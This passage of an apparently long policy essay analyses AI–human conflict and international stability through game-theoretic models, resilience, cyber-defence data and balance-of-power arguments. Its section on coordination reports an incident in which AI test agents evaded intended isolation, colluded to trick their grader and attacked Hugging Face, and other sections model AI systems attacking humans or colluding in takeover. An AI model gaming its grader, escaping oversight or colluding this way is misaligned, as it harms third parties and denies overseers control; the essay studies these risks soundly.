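With a contract, both sides do best by doing what they agreed to do. The AI also needs property rights, or its owner could confiscate whatever it earned. It needs the right to sue for harm because otherwise people could extract terms that favor them by threatening to destroy it.

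A gain of 3 is tiny compared with the 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack can happen only once and ends all trade, while the two sides can trade again and again. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained slightly more than 5,000. The larger game then looks like this:

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans trade** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

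Peace is now an equilibrium even if neither side can punish an attack, because a side that attacks eliminates its partner and loses the future trade between them.

### How secure is this peace?

The figure of 1,667 trades leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only if both sides are patient enough. If each trade is worth 3 and the discount factor from one trade to the next is δ, all future trade is worth

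3 / (1 − δ)

which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Otherwise no number of trades is enough.

The discount factor can also represent the chance that trade will continue. With one trade a day and no other discounting, peace is worth more than attack only if the yearly chance that trade will end is below about 20 per cent. An AI system might well think the chance is higher because it expects its owner to replace it, or people might think so because they expect AI to outgrow its need for them. Larger gains from trade make peace much more secure. If each trade were worth 30, even a 50 per cent yearly chance that trade will end wouldn't make an attack worthwhile.

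A known end date would make cooperation fail even between patient players, for the same reason that it undermines an agreement between states. Salib and Goldstein accept that their result requires trade with no fixed end.

They also acknowledge that mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because trade only turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. If V is the total value of peace to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is greater than

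1,000 / (V − 4,000)

When V is 5,100, just above the 5,000 that a successful attack is worth, each side must be 91 per cent confident that the other will keep the peace. The required confidence falls to 50 per cent when V is 6,000 and to 10 per cent when V is 14,000. Peace can therefore survive much suspicion only if the gains from trade are well above 5,000.

Salib and Goldstein think the law could help here too. By granting the rights, people would signal that they intended to trade, and each completed bargain would give both sides some evidence about the other. But an AI system that planned to attack later would also have a reason to complete its bargains until then.

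Later modelling builds on this game by asking what happens if the two sides already depend on each other when the first such AI appears. It keeps the single choice between attack and peace but changes the payoffs:

| Outcome (humans' payoff, AI's payoff) | Original game | Moderate dependence | Deep dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 500, 500 | 500, 500 |
| Only humans attack | 5,000, 0 | 3,000, 0 | 2,000, 0 |
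| Only AI attacks | 0, 5,000 | 0, 4,000 | 0, 3,000 |
| Neither attacks | 3,000, 3,000 | 3,500, 3,500 | 4,000, 4,000 |

With moderate dependence, AI manages supply chains and electricity grids, while people still run the power stations and data centres. People would now prefer peace if they could rely on it. But the AI would still gain by attacking, so people who realise this will attack first. Peace breaks down even if only one side has a strong enough motive to attack.

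With deep dependence, the AI also needs human labour to maintain and expand its data centres, so neither side wants to attack a peaceful partner. Humans should choose peace if they think the AI is more than 20 per cent likely to do the same, and the AI should choose peace if it thinks humans are more than 33 per cent likely to.

But part of this peace comes from people having more to lose by switching AI off. The payoff to humans from a successful attack falls from 5,000 to 2,000 because an attack would destroy systems they have come to rely on. Economic dependence gives both sides a reason for restraint, but it can also make it harder for people to act if restraint fails or the AI turns out to be more dangerous than they had thought.

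### When AI no longer needs people

Trade can't keep the peace between people and AI systems if people have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that people could remain useful even to AI systems that were better than them at everything, because of comparative advantage. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500.

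An AI system can copy itself, so it may not be short of time, but it could be short of computer chips. Suppose it wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. Using chips to control maintenance robots would leave fewer for finding primes, so it might prefer to pay people to maintain its servers. As it got better at finding primes, each chip this freed would be worth more to it.

The argument fails if the AI is short of something people need to live, such as energy rather than specialised chips. An AI system short of energy would do better to take over the power stations and leave people without power. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but add that a very capable system might build fusion reactors and end the energy shortage. Whether people stay useful would then depend partly on which shortage the AI solved first.

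The other danger is that the AI could win a war that destroyed little. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning what was left. Each would expect to get 40 per cent by fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more. If instead the AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 2 per cent, it would expect to get 97 per cent by fighting. A peaceful division would still be possible, but it would leave people with at most 3 per cent.

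Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it could ignore what it would lose by going to war. It would need cheap weapons that killed people without damaging anything useful, and did so before people could destroy the resources it wanted. If trade with AI led to enough new medicines and inventions, even a small share of the gains might make people rich.

Salib and Goldstein argue that the choice to dominate depends on whether domination is worth more than continued cooperation, so an actor that can dominate won't necessarily do so. This limits the thesis, because an actor with a DSA might keep trading if it gained more that way, just as a trading country in the repeated game might have little use for dominance.

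The reply is weaker if the AI could dominate people without losing their work. Comparative advantage gives a powerful actor a reason to want people's labour, but not always a reason to respect their rights. In the game, an attack ends trade, but a real victor could keep people alive and force them to maintain the servers without pay. Forced workers may work badly, and guarding them uses resources, so paying them might still be better for the AI. But an AI with very good surveillance might find guarding them easy.

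Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less violence between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This is reasonable evidence that trade makes conflict less attractive, but in most of these cases neither side could have wiped out the other at little loss to itself. Trade doesn't always prevent war even between rough equals. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

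Property rights might also help AI systems become strong enough to win, because the systems could spend their earnings on weapons or better hardware. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems keep their rights only if they didn't use their wealth to become more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein think rights would make no difference to a system that was already overwhelmingly powerful, but would reduce the danger from most others. The condition has to work early, however, because a court can't take rights away from a system strong enough to ignore its rulings.

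They would also deny AI systems the right to improve themselves, to keep their activities private or to reproduce freely. People take years to raise a child, whereas an AI system can copy itself almost at once. If the copies worked together, they could soon outnumber people and change the balance that the peace depended on.

### How many actors are there?

Whether AI systems are copies of one another matters for any plan that relies on them to restrain each other. Companies with different interests might form a coalition against the strongest company, whereas copies of one AI system might all join the same side. Salib and Goldstein argue that copies are best described as one decision-maker if they share the same goals and can coordinate.

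An incident in July 2026 showed that AI systems can coordinate on a large scale without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. It meant to isolate them from one another, but some found a way to communicate and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

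About 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they shared the aim of tricking the software that graded them, and the attack grew out of this effort. According to METR, the agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the grading worked.

The agents also divided up the work. One became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed on parts of theirs. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that could be traced to the coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group.

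A self-interested player in a prisoner's dilemma wouldn't take that risk without expecting something in return. These agents' cooperation seems to have depended more on a shared aim than on the threat of punishment. If so, it could be more stable than cooperation among states, because it wouldn't have to end when one member became too strong to punish.

The incident is weaker evidence about whether AI systems with different goals would form a coalition. All the agents ran on OpenAI's models, though not all on the same one, and they had similar tasks and the same grader to deceive. Agents from competing developers, working for customers with opposing interests, might have had much less reason to help one another. The agents also weren't trying to take power from people, and most of those that OpenAI launched never joined the group. Many may not have found it, but at least one did, judged the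 attack malicious and declined to take part.

The evidence also has gaps. METR studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them extremely long, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems that were often unreliable. A small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data. These problems make the account of the agents' motives less certain than the fact that hundreds of them worked together.

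The incident still gives a strong reason not to count AI systems as independent just because they run separately. Suppose a government uses ten AI systems to watch for a coup, and each has a 20 per cent chance of joining the plot instead of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten join is about one in ten million. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 20 per cent. Systems from different developers would probably be safer, but developers use similar training methods and data, so those systems might also fail together.

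## What could investment in resilience achieve?

A country can build resilience, the ability to absorb an attack or shock and still function and respond, at home and without the leader's consent. Threats of sabotage, by contrast, work only while the leader's data centres stay vulnerable, and promises of restraint depend on the leader keeping them. Resilience reduces what the leader would gain from an attack and makes retaliation harder to escape, though it doesn't make the leader's AI less capable. A follower that could still retaliate after an attack also has less reason to strike first out of fear.

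Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM Resilient Equilibrium, and thinks it is closer to what kept the nuclear peace. In his account, the superpowers held back because neither could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM would keep both sides permanently ready to strike first.

### When an attack pays

Suppose a leader is considering an attack that has a probability s of succeeding. Success brings a gain of V and no retaliation. Failure brings retaliation that costs the leader K. The attack pays only if sV is greater than (1 − s)K, which means

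s > K / (K + V)

To illustrate with made-up numbers, let V be 10 and K be 90. The threshold is then 0.9, so the victim only has to keep the leader less than 90 per cent sure that an attack would succeed.

Now suppose the leader must defeat two defences, such as a submarine fleet and a force of mobile missile launchers, and has a 95 per cent chance of beating each. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of beating both is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025. This is slightly above the threshold, so deterrence just fails. Adding a third independent defence of the same quality lowers the probability to about 0.86, so deterrence holds even though each defence would almost certainly fail alone.

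The victim could also reduce V. If it could restore its electricity and government quickly enough to halve the leader's gain, the threshold would rise to about 0.95 and two defences would be enough.

But a DSA might be worth far more than 10. If V were 1,000 and K were still 90, the leader would attack even with only a 9 per cent chance of success, and the victim would need 49 such defences to deter it. Resilience can deter a bid for world domination only if retaliation would be terrible even compared with the prize, so deterrence would still depend heavily on nuclear weapons or something equally destructive.

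It also depends on the defences failing for different reasons. Suppose all three run on the same software, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the leader has found a flaw that disables them all. If it hasn't, its chances are as before. Its overall chance of success is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.86, or about 0.9, which is back at the threshold. If the chance of a common flaw were above 90 per cent, adding more defences that use the same software could not bring the leader's chance of success below the threshold.

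Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one such flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model worked out how an attacker could exploit the flaw to forge the certificates that identify genuine websites, and so impersonate a bank or an email provider. Before the library's developers fixed it, unrelated organisations could have had the same weakness without knowing it.

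### What to protect

Retaliatory forces matter most for deterrence, because without them K could fall to almost nothing. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, illustrates how AI could threaten forces that take decades to build. In its scenario, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, so by 2040 the technology would have made a century of progress at the old pace. Before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines first went to sea, submarine detection would already be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retired.

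This thought experiment is not a forecast, but it is a good argument for keeping weapons in several places, each requiring a different technology to find. Command systems need similar variety, because a second radio link adds little if the same cyberattack would disable both.

A country that relies on AI systems for its economy and defence also needs to protect them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. Their strategy is meant to get the country through the arrival of AGI without disaster, whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Protecting the industry could involve measures from Mazarr's list, such as hiding and dispersing AI facilities, hardening them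 against attack and keeping spares.

Mazarr would also prepare the rest of society, with better security for critical infrastructure, training for the public, disaster recovery and practice at working when systems are partly down. He expects AI to cause a series of smaller emergencies before it causes any decisive shift in power. Terrorists might make a lethal pathogen, for example, or an AI system might do serious harm on its own. Few of these emergencies would come from a great power, and threatening a rival's data centres would do little to prevent them.

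*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) defines this kind of preparation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, given how widely it has already spread. The paper argues that controlling who gets a capability becomes less feasible as more developers appear, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains that control gets harder because the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls fast, even as the cost of building the best model keeps rising. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip in a couple of years. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to worry about anyone with enough soil.

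Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. During that time, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments could prepare for hacking by helping the operators of power grids and water systems rework their security, and by planning how to recover from an attack on the whole economy. They could prepare for engineered diseases by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing drugs that work on many viruses. Toner offers these as examples and says she isn't an expert in either field. She would lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and delaying the open release of models that have them.

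Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a related proposal in 2023, called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wants people to speed up work on technologies that favour defence over attack, such as secure software and protection against airborne disease, and he prefers ones that don't need a central authority to run them. This work can begin before anyone has identified a particular threat.

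Adaptation buffers protect a country against people who get a capability after its own defenders do. Toner limits her argument to misuse and leaves out the race at the frontier and AI takeover. The leader in that race may use a new capability before a follower has seen it, so the buffers don't protect the follower. A follower would therefore benefit most from measures that work without AI as good as the leader's, such as offline backups, spare electrical transformers, protective masks and well-hidden missiles.

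### Are defenders keeping up?

Hacking provides the most evidence so far. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete with 80 per cent reliability, based on how long they take human experts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 estimated 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, though AISI couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

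AISI also tests whether AI can carry out a complete attack on two simulated networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on one network and in 3 of 10 on the other, which no model had solved before. But nobody was defending these networks, and the AI started with access to them. The results are therefore stronger evidence that attackers are getting better tools than of how a well-defended organisation would fare.

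AISI has also estimated how long defenders have before such tools spread. On its cyber tests, open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, were 4 to 7 months behind the best models, down from 6 to 10 months in its 2025 evaluations. The estimate covers progress up to February 2026, so it may not hold for the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that later tests of Chinese open-weight models fit the same pattern.

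That is a short adaptation buffer. By convention, someone who finds a flaw gives the software's developer 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. If defenders found a flaw the day a new model appeared and the developer took the full 90 days, users would have one to four months to install the fix before an open-weight model could find the same flaw.

AI companies have tried to use this time by giving defenders their strongest models first. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners, which found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries later joined. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access for approved defenders and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model specialised for their work. OpenAI is also offering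 defenders $1 billion in credits. These are large commitments, but we can't tell from access and spending how many attacks they have prevented.

Fixing flaws is much slower than finding them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, but some overloaded maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic points out that most of the 90-day periods hadn't yet ended and that it may have missed some fixes.

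A later count, made nearly five months after the project began, was only a little better. It comes from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, of which about a tenth had reached maintainers. Its public ledger listed 202 as fixed and its dashboard listed 421, which is 8 to 16 per cent of the findings maintainers had received.

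The number of findings probably exaggerates the danger. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude had called 91.5 per cent serious, but maintainers agreed on only 51.3 per cent. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He also objects that Anthropic expects people to trust its claims without the details. Anthropic says that publishing details before users have installed fixes would put them at risk.

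Organisations are much better at fixing flaws in code they control. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using one of Anthropic's commercial tools fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. AISI used several models to search a test copy of its own research platform for two weeks, and fixed a flaw that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Repairs are slowest in free software that volunteers maintain and many organisations share, where a common weakness would also do the most damage.

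### When both sides invest more

The offence–defence balance describes how hard attacking is compared with defending. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that the balance can change as both sides invest more, even if neither gets ahead of the other. In some kinds of conflict, extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Software flaws show how this could happen. Suppose an attacker and a defender search the same program independently and each finds a share a of its flaws. The defender fixes a share f of those it finds before the attacker can use them. The attacker is left with a(1 − fa) of all the flaws:

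| Share of flaws each side finds | Defender fixes all it finds | Defender fixes half | Defender fixes a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 38% | 45% |
| 90% | 9% | 50% | 74% |

If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, better tools for finding flaws help the attacker until each side finds half of them, and then start to help the defender. If the defender fixes less than half of what it finds, better tools keep helping the attacker. The open-source maintainers in Project Glasswing had fixed well under half of the flaws reported to them, so for shared software, better tools may keep helping attackers for some time.

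Early access helps defenders because, with the model attackers will later use, they will probably find most of the same flaws first. But attackers can exploit those flaws until someone fixes them, so funding maintainers could well help more than a better model. OpenAI says in *Daybreak securing the world* that it is investing in the steps that follow discovery. Developers could also help by checking software with AI before release, which would leave fewer flaws for anyone to find.

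### When defence looks like a threat

Some defences would also help their owner attack. A country with enough missile interceptors, for example, could strike first and then stop the retaliation.

Other kinds of resilience can have the same effect, because a leader that can absorb retaliation has less to fear from attacking. If the leader's preparations halve the damage from retaliation in the model, from 90 to 45, the threshold for attacking falls from 90 to 82 per cent. The victim's three defences then no longer deter the leader, and the victim needs a fourth. Protecting hidden missiles and command links is safer for both sides, because it preserves a country's ability to retaliate without weakening its rival's. Masks and vaccines fall in between, because they would blunt a biological attack but not a nuclear one.

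Protecting data centres is harder to interpret. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to leave them unfortified so that rivals can sabotage a bid for dominance, whereas Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and harden them. If a government moves its data centres underground, its rivals may conclude that it is protecting a project to dominate them. Mazarr hopes that mutual promises and better intelligence would reduce this risk, but hiding data centres would make that intelligence harder to get.

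In *Coercive Cooperation*, Eric Drexler proposes making defence easy to recognise. He builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that states are least secure when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Drexler thinks advanced AI could reverse both conditions by designing and building huge numbers of defensive weapons, like his active shields, and by running inspections that confirm the weapons' limits without revealing other secrets.

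In Drexler's illustrative payoffs, each side gets 95 if both settle for defence. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek it, either could end up with 100 or −100. He thinks informed and rational states would choose mutual defence if they trusted each other. But he believes most governments don't consider it because they assume it is technically impossible.

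With these payoffs, a state could still gain 5 by seeking domination while its rival stayed defensive. Defence removes the temptation if it makes success uncertain enough. Suppose a failed bid leaves the attacker with −100. The attacker then risks losing 195 to gain 5, so the bid is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 97.5 per cent. Even a fairly weak defence would be enough to deter it. But Drexler concedes that his figures measure material wealth and may leave out the satisfaction of defeating an enemy. If domination were worth 200, the threshold would fall to 65 per cent.

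A state that sees this opportunity first would have to persuade a rival that doesn't, even though military institutions are built to win wars and each side fears the other will cheat. Drexler suggests applying pressure, preferably through warnings rather than threats, a distinction he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A state making a threat promises a punishment that may harm it too much to carry out, whereas a warning describes what will happen anyway. Here, the warning would be that an uncontrolled arms race could destroy both countries. Drexler also expects arms manufacturers to resist investment in resilience less than they would resist disarmament, because they could build the defensive systems.

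His case is weakest on the technology. He argues that defence is feasible because very advanced AI could provide it if deployed in the right places, for example by monitoring gene synthesis everywhere to stop engineered pandemics. He admits that surveillance on this scale sounds dystopian, and hopes that AI will also help to govern it. A country that gets such AI well before the others could also use it to attack before anyone has built the defences. Even if mutual defence would be stable once it existed, rivals might not be able to reach it safely.

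### Unknown attacks and unpaid bills

A much more capable AI might avoid the defences by finding an attack that nobody had prepared for, or it might overwhelm them. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

A country can prepare for some attacks it can't foresee. Food stores, spare parts and a government that can work without computer networks are useful whatever caused the emergency. They limit what the attacker gains, even if they don't make the attack less likely to succeed.

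But these preparations take time. Toner doesn't like humanity's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic upheaval and a risk of losing control of AI. Mazarr is more confident because he expects gradual progress. If he is wrong, his strategy loses much of its advantage over MAIM.

Even with enough time, the people who could pay for resilience may not want to. Suppose better security would cost a water company $5 million, save it $3 million and save the rest of the country $10 million. The country as a whole would gain $8 million, but the company would lose $2 million, so it won't pay unless the government subsidises or requires the work. The government also has a reason to delay, because voters rarely notice when an attack has been prevented.

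Resilience is easier to justify than most preparations for a DSA because it also protects against ordinary criminals, storms and pandemics. A government can start without trusting its rivals or believing that superintelligence is near. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive national AI strategy, an argument that might appeal to officials who care more about winning than about stability.

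China most needs protection but may be the last to get it. Anthropic plans to expand Project Glasswing with the American government and its allies, which would make the leading bloc harder to attack while China relied on its own models to find flaws. Fixes to open-source software are an exception, because Chinese users can install them as easily as Americans can.

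## Can a balance of power be kept, and at what price?

Resilience makes a weaker country harder to defeat, but it leaves the stronger one free to keep pulling ahead. A balance of power would prevent that. If no actor gets far enough ahead to defeat all the others together, the others can keep punishing anyone who breaks an agreement and don't have to rely on the leader's promises.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the standard account of balancing in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). A state that fears a stronger one can try to catch up by building up its own economy and armed forces, or it can ally with others in the same position. Waltz expected states free to choose to join the weaker side, because the stronger side threatens them.

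Balancing has often worked slowly, and sometimes not at all. European powers formed seven coalitions against France between 1792 and 1815 before they finally defeated Napoleon. In ancient China, Qin broke up its six rivals' alliances with bribes and separate deals, then conquered them one by one between 230 and 221 BC.

### Why AI may outrun an alliance

Suppose a leader has 1 unit of power and three followers have 0.5 each, for a combined 1.5. If the leader's power relative to theirs doubles every five years, it will overtake the three combined in almost three years. If it doubles every six months, it will overtake them in three and a half months. An alliance that takes a year to negotiate would be in time in the first case but not in the second.

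The followers also have to notice that they need an alliance. A company can use its best model internally for months before announcing it, whereas an aircraft carrier is harder to hide. In the slower case, the followers could fail to notice for almost two years and still have a year left to organise. In the faster case, any delay would leave them too little time.

Even an alliance that formed in time might be weak, because countries can't combine AI models the way they combine armies and budgets. To get one excellent model, five countries with mediocre ones would have to pool their chips, data and researchers and train a new one. CFR counts forty notable American models in 2024, fifteen Chinese and three European. It warns that the European Union, India, Japan and other middle powers may never catch up if AI starts to improve itself and the cost of building it stays enormous.

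These countries might do better by withholding what the leader needs. A Dutch company makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Withholding the machines and chips would slow any leader. But the Netherlands and Taiwan rely on American protection, so this tactic is more useful against China than against the United States.

### Giving followers the technology

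When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model too, which limits how far behind they have to be. This mostly helps small countries and companies that couldn't have built a good model themselves. It does less for the balance between the two strongest powers, because a leader with five times the computing power can run five times as many copies of the same model and add secret improvements. Nobody can recall the weights after release, and criminals can download them as easily as governments can.

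Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits with countries that join them, and use measures such as export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to spread civilian nuclear technology. That plan also shows how sharing can go wrong, since India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

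The suppliers could keep the chips at home and share only remote access, or only the medicines and profits that AI produced. The recipients would become richer but no more independent, since the suppliers could cut them off. CFR thinks AI companies might cut off weaker states in disputes over tax or content moderation. These benefits give a country a reason to accept a leader but not the means to resist one, so O'Keefe's plan is better suited to holding a leading coalition together than to balancing against it.

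### Limits on everyone

Rivals could instead agree to limit themselves. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States and Japan fixed the total tonnage of their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. Battleships are easy to count, so each country could check on the others. The competition then moved to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty didn't limit. Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936.

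A treaty could similarly cap the computing power in each side's data centres, which would help the side with less. But like a cap on training runs, this cap would need frequent revision as software improved, and satellites could not show which side had the better software.

The powers could also build the limits into the chips themselves, using the hardware guarantees already discussed to make a promise of restraint binding. The third part of the designers' 2025 report, on international security, considers two kinds of agreement. In one, the chips only provide evidence of what they are doing, so each side can verify the other's compliance. In the other, the chips enforce shared rules automatically, and the parties change the rules by sending the chips cryptographically signed updates. These rules might cap the computing power that either bloc could use for one training run.

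Automatic enforcement would protect a follower better than an ordinary treaty, because the leader couldn't simply stop complying. But it wouldn't cover chips without the mechanisms. Anyone who could sign updates alone would also control much of the world's AI, which might amount to a DSA. The parties could require several signatures for each update, but then any one of them might be able to block an urgent one.

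In a joint international project, the rivals would build AI together. The weaker members would gain most, because they would get a share in AI that they couldn't have built. But the country hosting the data centres might seize them, and staff might take what they learned home to a secret national project. Members could guard against seizure by spreading the hardware across several countries and requiring several governments to approve each use. They would also need voting rules that the rivals would accept, and Stalin rejected the Baruch Plan because he expected to be outvoted.

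An agreed pace of development can favor the leader or the follower, depending on how the parties define it. Suppose capability doubles every four months and the follower is eight months behind, so the leader is four times as capable. If both slow down on the same day to one doubling a year, the leader stays four times as capable, but the follower's lag grows from eight months to two years. If each must stop at a fixed level of capability until it meets a safety standard, the leader gets there first, and the follower can catch up while the leader waits. The leader will probably prefer the first rule and the follower the second.

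### Why would the leader agree?

Many of these arrangements help the follower more than the leader. A leader might still accept one if the race is dangerous and it isn't sure of winning. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. An agreement would divide the 10 between the two sides and lower the risk of catastrophe to 5 per cent. The table shows how dangerous the race must be before the leader does better by agreeing:

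| Leader's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe | Leader gets half | Leader gets 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Above 5% risk | Agrees even if racing is safe |
| 60% | Above 21% risk | Above 5% risk |
| 90% | Above 47% risk | Above 37% risk |

The surer a leader is of winning, the more danger it will tolerate before it agrees to a deal. The best time to negotiate is therefore before anyone knows who will win, and later agreements will probably have to give the leader a larger share. The follower should often accept a smaller one. With a one-in-ten chance of winning, it can expect at most 1 from racing, compared with 3.8 from a 40 per cent share under the agreement.

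A leader may have other reasons to agree. The United States could have outbuilt every other navy in 1922, but Congress didn't want to pay for the ships. Today's leader might want to avoid sabotage, or might doubt that it could control the AI it was racing to build. These reasons could disappear as its technology improved, so an agreement would probably fail if it only divided the gains and didn't also keep the leader's advantage from growing.

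### The case for one leading coalition

Other writers would prefer a clear winner to a balance, as long as the winner is democratic. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* proposes that the United States offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that the United States will win decisively. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept rules against the spread of dangerous AI.

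Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente" of democracies in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The coalition would gain a clear lead in AI and use it to secure military superiority. It would also offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As Amadori and colleagues note, he hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently had the upper hand.

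A dominant coalition would have advantages. Bostrom argued that a singleton could solve coordination problems that separate states cannot, including arms races, and a dominant coalition might solve many of the same ones. It could slow down whenever its AI looked dangerous, without worrying that a rival would overtake it, and it would have fewer projects to inspect. Voters could replace its members' governments, and a member could refuse to help with an unjust war.

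But these internal checks would be weak if one member owned nearly all the AI, as the United States might. Aschenbrenner's offer would also come when China could no longer punish a broken promise, and a Chinese government that foresaw this might attack beforehand.

A lasting victory would also concentrate power within the winning countries, which is why Katzke and Futerman thought winning the race could end American democracy. Amodei shares some of this concern, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as ranking AI companies just below authoritarian governments as a source of risk. If the leading coalition went wrong in this way, nobody outside it would be strong enough to correct it.

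### Would a better model bring domination?

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to treat as one. They assume that AI could in principle give a superpower a DSA, that American dominance would be good, that the United States could achieve it soon enough to justify the investment, and that racing is still its best option after other countries react. Someone could accept the first two claims and reject the others.

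He particularly doubts the third. Industrialised countries have failed to establish contact with the Stone Age people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal. This suggests that superior technology may not achieve a political aim by morally acceptable means, which matters because advocates of racing usually want American values to prevail, not to ruin China. It is weaker evidence about conquest, because India could plainly take the island if it were willing to kill the inhabitants. If the race produced only a smaller advantage, Mateusz thinks the result could resemble the Cold War, with proxy wars and better weapons on both sides.

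Stefan Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Amodei, who has warned that Chinese projects with a lead in AI could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard agrees that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves, but points out that a better model is not sufficient, because drones also need minerals, factories and trained troops. He also finds it inconsistent to warn that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese government.

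This criticism weakens the case for a leading coalition, because the lead might not be worth the danger of pursuing it. It weakens the case for strict parity just as much, because if a modest lead in models doesn't bring domination, rivals can tolerate some inequality and still punish one another. They would need to watch for the particular abilities that could disable retaliation, and could worry less about who had the best models.

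### What a balance leaves unsolved

A world with no dominant power could still destroy itself. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. Some people would have used one, and a balance among governments would not have stopped them. He argues that some future technology could make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world greatly strengthened its policing and global governance. Suppose each holder of such a technology independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year. The chance of at least one disaster that year is then about 3 per cent with three holders and about 40 per cent with fifty.

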